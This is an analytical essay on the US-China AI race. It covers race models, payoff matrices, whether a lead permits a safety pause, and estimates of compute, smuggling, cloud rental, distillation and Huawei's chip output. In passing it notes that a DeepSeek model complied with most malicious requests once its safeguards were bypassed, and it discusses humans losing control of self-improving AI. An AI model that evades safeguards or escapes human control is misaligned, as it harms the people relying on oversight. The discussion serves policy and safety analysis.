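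In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic expects that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, competitive pressure will lead companies in both countries to release models faster and skip prudent testing, and governments to put off safety rules. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful to begin with. Only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about who leads, but they don't show that a closer race makes anyone less careful.

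### The model in *Racing to the precipice*

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

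Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its chance of success. If it accepts second place, it can expect s × (1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − Δ is larger than s × (1 − e), which is the same as saying that s is larger than Δ ÷ e. The leader can raise its safety to that point without tempting the second team to overtake, so

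leader's safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the gap to 0.4 raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the leader can take every precaution and still win. This is the effect Amodei describes.

Halving the enmity has the same effect on the leader's safety as doubling the gap. This means the follower's enmity, because the leader has to cut safety only if the follower would take large risks to avoid losing. Suppose export controls widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.3, but also lead Beijing to see an American victory as worse than it had thought, so its enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The leader's safety is then 0.3 ÷ 0.75, or 0.4, the same as before the controls. If enmity rose any further, the controls would have made a disaster more likely. When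 Amodei writes that the best outcome would be an "eternal 1991", he may be raising Beijing's enmity and so shrinking the safety margin he wants the lead to provide.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result comes from comparing teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case, calculated from their formulas with e at 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

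| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the first row, every team chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the top of the range of capabilities (here, 1). A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it has less reason to cut them. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take that risk, as does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

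Adding teams usually increases the risk, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and gain very little by cutting corners. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

This complicates proposals for openness between the US and China. Inspections and shared test results could help the two sides trust each other, but without an agreement, the follower would also learn how close it was to the leader. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

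The model shows that Amodei's mechanism is coherent, but not how large the effect is. The model's quantities have no units, so nobody can say whether an 18-month lead corresponds to a gap of 0.1 or 0.6. Teams choose their safety level once and learn nothing from each other. The leader gains nothing from winning by more than it needs to, so it spends its whole surplus on safety. A country that also wanted military superiority would have a reason to keep some of that surplus.

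### Whether racing is a prisoner's dilemma

Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone races, but whether a country should race depends on what it expects from winning and what it expects its rival to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. They first lower the payoff of a mutual race to reflect the risks of accidents, misuse and war. They then lower the payoff of racing alone, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else.

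Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, rate winning much lower still. They argue that the winner of a race to superintelligence would have to survive three dangers: war with its rivals, loss of control over its own system, and a seizure of power at home by the few people running that system.

| Payoffs to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | When holding back is better |
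|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Never |
| With the risks of a mutual race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Never |
| With doubts about dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Never; equal if the rival is certain to hold back |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | If the rival is more than 11% likely to hold back |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third row. This is true only if a dominant strategy has to be better whatever the rival does. A country that races loses nothing if its rival holds back and gains something if its rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival still does better by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, but this result depends only on the order of the numbers.

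These payoffs alone are therefore not enough to support their case for restraint. They also argue that racing makes a country's rival more likely to race, and that agreements with inspections and penalties can make the rival less likely to. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

Katzke and Futerman's payoffs describe what they call a trust dilemma, in which both countries would rather hold back and each would race only because it feared that the other would. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above 1/9. Inspections could then miss many violations and still give each country enough confidence to hold back. But the threshold is this low only because mutual restraint is assigned a value of 10. If it were worth only 3, a country would have to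 think its rival more than 50% likely to hold back.

These models can't settle whether to race, because the answer depends on payoffs the modeler chooses, but they can show what follows from a belief about those payoffs. If a lone winner would be better off than under mutual restraint, sustaining restraint requires a way to punish cheating. If the winner would be worse off, each side mainly needs evidence that the other is holding back.

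Katzke and Futerman also raise a more direct objection to the safety margin: a lead large enough to leave room for caution is also large enough to provoke an attack. The case for racing rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. If so, a government that saw itself losing would have a reason to attack the leader's project before it succeeded. Rivals might not attack if they had not grasped the stakes, but then the leader would have had no need to race. The leader could try to keep the project secret, but large data centres are hard to hide. Rivals might also hold off because they still expected to win, but only if the race were so close that the safety buffer would be "completely absent".

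The objection applies to a race for superintelligence and is much weaker against a one-year lead in finding software flaws. Katzke and Futerman themselves accept that the US could keep a general technological advantage without entering such a race.

One of their own examples can support export controls. Suppose the US thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it waits, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considered those outcomes equally bad would build the system, even though doing so would risk human survival. If controls cut the chance of a Chinese system from 20% to 5%, the same government would do better to wait.

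### The case for a truce in a close contest

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 led Amodei to call for tighter controls. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), published in Lawfare, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Goldstein and Salib ask readers to imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with an opponent ten miles away, may reasonably run, but two runners who start side by side should agree to cancel the race.

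Suppose, for example, that each country thinks being dominated is twice as bad as dominating is good, and that a truce is worth zero. Each will prefer racing to a truce only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds. If their chances are equal, both want a truce. If the US has a 90% chance of winning, it prefers to race, while China still wants a truce.

A policy that widens the American lead weakens America's reason to negotiate. But Anthropic predicts that talks will go best when the US has a large advantage, because its lead would give it more influence over safety in China. The two arguments partly concern different deals. Goldstein and Salib want to preserve the present balance of power, and propose a joint laboratory that would give both countries the most powerful systems at the same time. Anthropic wants to improve Chinese safety practices while democracies stay ahead.

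In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes no precautions when the gap between it and its nearest rival is zero, so a tie is the worst position to be in if a truce is impossible. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was fairly sceptical about cooperation with China, though he thought the US should try. He imagined that treaties might make things 10% safer, and thought that only truly compelling evidence of danger could lead two competing superpowers to stop.

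Goldstein and Salib also consider races with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before. AI development could work this way if AI systems helped to build better ones. The further ahead a country was, the more reason it would have to push on rather than slow down to be careful. Anthropic expects something like this, writing that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. If that is right, a leader that paused for six months would lose six months of compounding growth, and it would lose the most when its lead was largest.

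### Competition among American companies

In the Oxford model, the leader's safety depends on the gap between the first team and the second, whichever countries they are in. Suppose that two American companies have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.95 and the best Chinese company has 0.6, and that the second American company has an enmity of 0.25 and the Chinese company has one of 0.8. The leader could choose a safety of 0.5 if the Chinese company were its only competitor, but the second American company limits it to 0.2. If export controls then reduce the Chinese company's capability to 0.2, the leader is no safer than before.

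Amodei's answer, which he gave to ChinaTalk, is that Western companies can all be brought under one law, so each can know that the others are taking the same precautions. Even the threat of a law can improve their behaviour, since a careless company risks attracting regulators. No such authority governs both the US and China. At Davos in January 2026, he discussed the point with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Amodei said that if America stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that they could work it out.

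That may be so, but a lead over China only makes the law or the agreement easier to accept, and someone still has to pass or sign it. Companies would compete for customers even if China had no AI industry. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) observe that American and other developers change places at the top of the rankings every month. They also think that talk of a race gives developers that neglect safety "a convenient alibi".

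In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list racing between companies as a drawback of light regulation, and say they have seen no credible account of how that arrangement could stay stable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt, so they are not neutral about the alternatives. Still, their point about companies holds whether or not China is two years behind. Export controls without domestic rules would leave American companies with much the same reasons to hurry.

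### Whether the leader would slow down

A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer can safely handle AI up to some level of capability, and tests can show in advance that its next system will exceed that level. This helps only if the developer can then stop, an ability that Carlsmith calls capability restraint. Racing weakens this ability. It also leaves less time to study each system, because a developer that moves twice as fast replaces each model in half the time. Amodei prefers holding China back to speeding up US development, which avoids some of this problem, but only if the US doesn't speed up anyway.

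The US government's record so far is discouraging. Arbel and Tokson recount that President Trump began his term by rescinding an order that had required basic safety reports from AI companies, and that the administration's AI Action Plan then called for cutting red tape to win the race. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means that AI systems act as people intend. The US was ahead of China throughout. Supporters of a larger lead can reply that they would expect this, because a lead of months was too short for anyone to relax. They would then need to say how long a lead must be before a government with these priorities would slow down.

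Companies may behave differently. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, which showed that a leading developer can hold back a model for a while. But limiting who can use a finished model is easier than delaying the next one, and Amodei's six months would probably require both.

The pause also has to be long enough to complete the necessary safety research. In his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues that people will learn to build AGI before they learn to control it. He calls the contest a suicide race, because both sides lose if either one finishes, and says that waiting another couple of decades for AGI would be worth it. Barnett and Scher also think this research could take decades. If it does, a lead of 12 to 24 months is far too short.

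Arguably, a lead of months could be enough. Safety researchers may learn much more from the most capable systems than from weaker ones, and those systems may do some of the research themselves. Six months of work with a very good model could therefore achieve more than several years without one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this may be true of technical research, but reply that such models help much less with passing laws, reaching agreements or adapting institutions, which take time however good the models are.

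Tegmark would avoid the problem by having each country limit its own companies. Companies could sell "tool AI", which people can control, if it met national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. Nobody could release AGI until its makers had shown quantitatively that it was safe enough, and the riskiest development would also need approval. He expects governments to adopt such standards for their own protection, without waiting for a treaty. That would work if both governments shared his view of the danger, but a government that thought its own developers could control AGI might see the other country's standards as a chance to get ahead.

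Some critics doubt that caution slows developers much. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri examines the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win, which he sums up as "win first, tidy up later". He rejects the three assumptions it depends on: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that the security gained from being first outweighs the new dangers. On the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and attract investment. If he is right, the subtraction in Armstrong and colleagues' scores overstates how much caution slows developers, and they can be careful without a two-year lead.

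Much of the research Abiri relies on for this concerns environmental rules, though, and standards for car exhausts may be a poor guide to the effects of a six-month delay to a frontier model. He also argues mainly against people who want to abolish safety rules to gain speed, whereas Amodei wants a lead partly so that the US can adopt such rules without falling behind.

### How long a lead lasts and what winning brings

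A leader that plans to pause needs to know how quickly its lead will shrink. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks so easily that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. By contrast, leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, which Arbel and Tokson attribute to the factories, capital and practical know-how those products require.

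Their examples suggest that a lead based on hardware would last longer than one based on ideas, which supports chip controls. Similarly, in Gan's illustrative model, a follower short of compute needs a year to catch a leader that stops, so the leader could pause for six months and still be ahead.

Theft of the leader's model weights could remove the lead much faster than that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined effort by a well-resourced state. In 2025, experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three. A rival that stole the weights would still need chips to run and improve the model, but it would no longer be two years behind. Anyone who wants a lead for the sake of safety should therefore care about protecting weights at least as much as about chip supply.

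Advocates of racing often assume that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this may require a very large lead. If AI improves in small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Arbel and Tokson add that a leader could make its victory permanent only by conquering its rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research or forcing it into submission. Otherwise, they write, the race has no finish line. Anthropic also sees no finish line and expects an "ongoing contest for advantage".

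If there is no finish line, a single six-month pause is not enough, because each new generation of models brings its own dangers. The leader would have to be careful repeatedly, rebuilding its lead each time. Barnett and Scher list seven things that an American project to dominate AI would have to get right, including staying ahead, avoiding war, keeping control of the technology and preventing a seizure of power at home. Even if each had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of achieving all seven would be about 48%.

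The best argument for lasting dominance is that AI systems might start to improve themselves, quickly turning a small lead into a huge one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because returns usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would still limit growth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the faster AI improves, the more likely people are to lose control of it, in which case no country would have the advantage.

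A supporter of the lead could answer that an extra year would be most valuable when AI systems are about to start improving themselves. The leader could pause then and work on safety for months before anyone else got that far. To do so, it would have to recognise the moment in advance and stop when it had the most to gain from continuing.

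## How large the lead is and whether controls produce it

Amodei's plan for a six-month safety pause assumes a two-year lead, but the actual lead is much shorter. In November 2026 Dan Wang, writing in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, estimated that American developers were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and that the US had roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China. Critics of export controls take the short model lead as a sign that the policy doesn't work. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and not only because of smuggling. Supporters answer that the controls have limited China's supply of chips, and that Chinese developers have kept up by getting around them.

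### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that Huawei would produce only 4% as much total computing performance as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, soon after President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales. McGuire took both companies' published specifications for their upcoming chips, multiplied each chip's total processing performance (TPP) by the number he expected the company to make, and compared the totals.

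The 4% and 2% figures come from his high case, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, far more than most analysts expected. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many, which puts it at under 3% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

Epoch AI later reached nearly the same share for 2026 using a different method, which Somala and Bye (2026) summarise in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. It calculated how many chips Huawei could make with the high-bandwidth memory available from each source, since memory limits Huawei's production most. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to ship 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's share is therefore just under 4%, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

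About 430,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the US restricted it in December 2024, or that smugglers brought in during 2025. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

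These comparisons use "H100-equivalents", which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed divided by the H100's. Peak speed leaves out memory and software, which can matter as much. Nvidia's advantage over the Huawei chips that China could make in 2026 with its own memory is about 200 to 1 in peak speed, but about 70 to 1 in how fast the chips move data to and from memory. However, Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably achieve a smaller share of their peak speed.

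One company's output also doesn't represent a whole country's. Nvidia sells to the whole world, Google and Amazon make their own AI chips, and Huawei has several Chinese competitors. Developers also still use chips they bought in earlier years, when more Nvidia products were legal in China. The American advantage in installed chips is therefore much smaller than the advantage in new production. In spring 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled data on more than 500 supercomputers, found about three-quarters of their total performance in the US and 15% in China, a ratio of 5 to 1. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the current advantage at 9 to 1.

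Anthropic also cites a study estimating that if the US tightened its restrictions, it would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic does not explain how the study reached that figure. The figure assumes a policy that the US had not adopted as of May 2026, so it does not measure the lead at that time.

### What satellites show at Horinger

Production estimates depend on company roadmaps and guesses about factories. Satellite images offer a partial check, because a building full of AI chips needs a lot of visible cooling equipment. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), written for Epoch AI, uses this method on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on each roof, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and worked out how much electricity the computers inside could use. They left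 out one group of buildings with too little cooling for modern AI chips. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers suggested which of the other buildings were running.

To estimate the number of chips from electricity, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. This gave roughly 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together they have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger therefore has about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the interval for Horinger corresponds to 3% to 12%.

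Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which is growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when a building now under construction should open.

The 7% compares two sites, not two countries. It is most informative about the largest training run a Chinese developer could carry out in one place with Chinese chips, and much less informative about developers who train on Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

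| What the estimate compares | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Installed AI supercomputers, spring 2025 | 5 to 1 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Total computing capacity, November 2026 | 7 to 1 | Hoover Institution |
| Total AI compute, October 2026 | 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| Compute available to each country if the US tightened its rules | 11 to 1 | Study cited by Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, November 2026 | 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |
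| New chips from Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 | 25 to 1 | Epoch AI; McGuire's high case |
| New chips from Nvidia and Huawei, 2027 | 50 to 1 | McGuire's high case |

### How many months ahead

Analysts measure a model lead in months by taking the best Chinese model's score on a test and finding when an American model first reached it. Most recent estimates fall between three and nine months. In April 2026 Chan told Congress that the best Chinese models trailed by several months or more, and Anthropic said much the same in May. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI forecasts, expects China to be three to six months behind. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, which fits the lower estimates because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

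By another measure, the lead has almost disappeared. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a 2026 Stanford University study as finding that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". According to *US vs China*, an online collection of data, Stanford put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023. These figures come from Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer.

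Visitors to such a site mostly ask questions that any leading model can answer well, and they may vote for a pleasant style. A model that is much better at a week-long programming project therefore wins few extra votes for it. Chan saw a clear American lead in that kind of work, as well as in mathematics and reasoning. Percentage points also don't translate directly into time. If the best score rises by one point a month, a gap of 2.7 points represents less than three months, but if progress on the test has nearly stopped, the same gap could represent a year.

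Estimates of the lead depend heavily on which models are compared, as Kimi K3 showed. Moonshot said that K3, released on 16 July 2026, performed about as well as the best American models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so if Moonshot was right, the lead had shrunk to about five weeks. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that independent evaluators ranked K3 third on a leading index of capabilities, behind two American systems. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire called K3 probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model anywhere. He countered Moonshot's comparison with Fable by citing a joint assessment by the American and British governments.

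These rankings also cover only models that evaluators can use. Including restricted models such as Mythos Preview would show a longer lead. That comparison is more relevant to defence, because defenders can start preparing once they get the model.

K3 changed the politics at least as much as it changed estimates of the gap. Fedasiuk wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) that its release had "compressed a year's worth of unresolved AI policy debate into a single news cycle". But any estimate made just after a Chinese release will show a smaller gap than one made just after an American release. By the time Wang wrote in November, American companies had released more models, and he estimated the gap at six to nine months.

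### Why seven times the compute buys only months

If AI is improving as fast as Epoch AI thinks, a sevenfold lead in compute should produce a lead of only months in AI models. If methods improve tenfold and the chip supply grows 2.5-fold each year, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present position in about seven months. If methods improved only twofold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the follower would need more than 14 months.

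Wang's two numbers are therefore consistent, and the short model lead does not show that compute has stopped mattering. A lead of this size would not provide two years.

The size of the lead also depends on how each country divides its chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. OpenAI therefore has roughly five to ten times as much as DeepSeek, which is similar to the national ratio. But if the Chinese government pooled most of the country's chips in one project, that project could have as much compute as Google. Parrack considers this possibility as an objection to his own argument that the US has room to slow its frontier development because its main advantage is in compute. He expects that advantage to become more valuable as AI systems do more of the research, since a country with more chips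 can run more of these systems.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

China would have less compute if everyone had obeyed the export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, and Epoch AI added an estimate of what investigators missed.

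If the median is right, smuggling increased China's stock of compute by about half. Under the delay formula, ending smuggling completely would have put China about two months further behind if methods improve tenfold a year. That gain is modest compared with two years but large compared with a lead of six months.

In the best-known prosecution, the US government charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. That sum would buy about 60,000 Nvidia B300 chips at Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 each, and together they would have nearly twice Horinger's computing power. The servers probably held fewer chips than that, because their other parts are also expensive. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced nearly $420 million in smuggling-related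 penalties over 12 months, about a sixth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

The worst known failure of the controls was at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about three million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for a Chinese company that was secretly buying for Huawei. RAND estimated that their combined computing power equaled that of about a million H100s. Many of the dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C came from Taiwan, so the chip does not prove that China can manage without foreign factories.

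Renting compute abroad may now matter more than smuggling chips. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's account of a South China Morning Post article, puts the compute that China rents abroad at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's expected output for that year.

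Cloud providers do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, so nobody outside those companies can check these numbers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only place the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure assumes that Chinese companies rent everything American developers don't use, so it is a ceiling and not a likely value. Because counts of the chips that Chinese companies own leave out rented ones, this wide range makes the compute lead itself uncertain. Adding a million rented chips to a stock of about two million would cut the American advantage by a third.

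### Distillation and better methods

Distillation gives developers some of the results of American compute without the chips. Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers set up thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It quotes a Chinese state-owned news outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which the country's AI developers depend. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a way to avoid building one's own supply of training data. In July 2026, the month K3 was released, Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

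The Chinese sources make it hard to dismiss distillation as an American company's excuse, but how many months it saves is much less certain. Only the American developers can see the suspicious accounts, and a copied model may do better on tests that resemble the answers it learned from than on unfamiliar work. A Chinese developer can't distill a model it can't query, such as Mythos Preview, so holding a model back protects the lead in a way that chip controls do not.

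Chinese developers have also found better methods of their own. Chan's examples are DeepSeek's sparse attention and Moonshot's linear attention. An ordinary language model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Sparse attention makes only the comparisons that seem likely to matter. Linear attention replaces the growing list of earlier tokens with a fixed-size summary, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. Both methods save the most work on long documents and long programming tasks.

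Scarce chips gave Chinese developers a strong reason to look for such savings, and Anthropic acknowledges that some observers see this as a drawback of the controls. It replies that testing new methods also takes compute, so a developer with more chips will usually find more savings. Published methods also help both sides. If DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the cost of processing long documents, American companies can use it on far more chips.

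### Closing three routes at once

The remote-access rule of November 2026 took effect while American companies and officials were also acting against smuggling and distillation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, expects these measures together to lengthen the American lead to about nine months, from between three and six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end of the estimated lead.

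Moonshot may suffer more than that average suggests. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas chips. Moonshot is young and rents much of its compute, so it has less to fall back on than Alibaba or Huawei, which own data centres in China.

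The forecasts are plausible if Chinese developers lose a large share of their compute. With methods improving tenfold a year, losing a little over two-fifths of their compute would delay them by three extra months, and losing about two-thirds would delay them by six. Anthropic adds that distillation needs a minimum amount of compute, so losing chips could also make copying harder.

A complete loss is unlikely in the near term. BIS may grant some licences, and companies can try to hide who the final customer is. Developers could also buy more Huawei chips or seek licensed H200s. The first good evidence will be the dates and quality of the models that Chinese companies release in 2027.

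### Whether the controls build up Huawei

Huang and others argue that a ban on American chips gives Huawei the market and the income it needs to catch up. Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million AI cards in China and domestic companies shipped 1.65 million, about half of those from Huawei. A later Tom's Hardware article, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, reports that the company's forecast for 2026 is up from $7.5 billion the year before, and quotes Huang as putting Nvidia's share in China at zero.

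A larger market share for Huawei need not mean more compute for China, because Huawei could have the whole Chinese market and still not make enough chips to meet demand. Bernstein Research projects, according to Forkast, that Chinese production capacity will exceed Chinese demand by 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents that year using Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia to make nearly a hundred million. These forecasts could both be right only if Chinese demand stayed very small by American standards.

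Huawei's sales are limited by how many chips it can make. The US also restricts the tools and memory that Huawei's suppliers need, so extra orders don't quickly become extra chips. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's processors, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. McGuire noticed that, by Huawei's published figures, the Ascend 950 planned for 2026 would be slower than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because Huawei had to switch from TSMC's dies to SMIC's, and chose smaller ones so that fewer would have defects.

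Chinese chip production should still grow substantially. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its output this year. That would be only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it would be enough to train models far beyond today's. It would therefore be a mistake for a defence plan to assume that China will remain short of chips indefinitely.

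DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and returned to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* confirms that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and adds that the company still served most of its users on Western hardware. Running a finished model is easier than training one, and Huawei has since improved at this. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

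Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. But according to Anthropic, American officials and journalists say that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned Nvidia chips. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

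The best argument for Huang's view is about software. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because leading AI developers have spent years finding their faults. Export controls push Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips and find the faults in its tools instead, and Huawei can use what it learns to design better chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could plausibly improve faster this way than its published specifications suggest, but that the process has barely begun. Selling Nvidia chips to China would slow this process, but it would also immediately relieve China's chip shortage, which the defensive-lead argument requires to last.

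Chinese companies have said repeatedly that the chip shortage hurts them. DeepSeek has called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper, according to McGuire. In January 2026, several industry leaders played down the idea that China was about to overtake the US, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). They have reasons to complain because they want more chips and lower expectations. But their statements agree with the production data and contradict the Chinese government's preferred message that controls are futile.

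So far, the controls on finished chips have given Huawei customers, but the controls on tools and memory have kept it from making enough chips to supply them. The risk Huang describes would become more serious if the US kept the controls on finished chips but let those on tools and memory weaken.

### China without the controls

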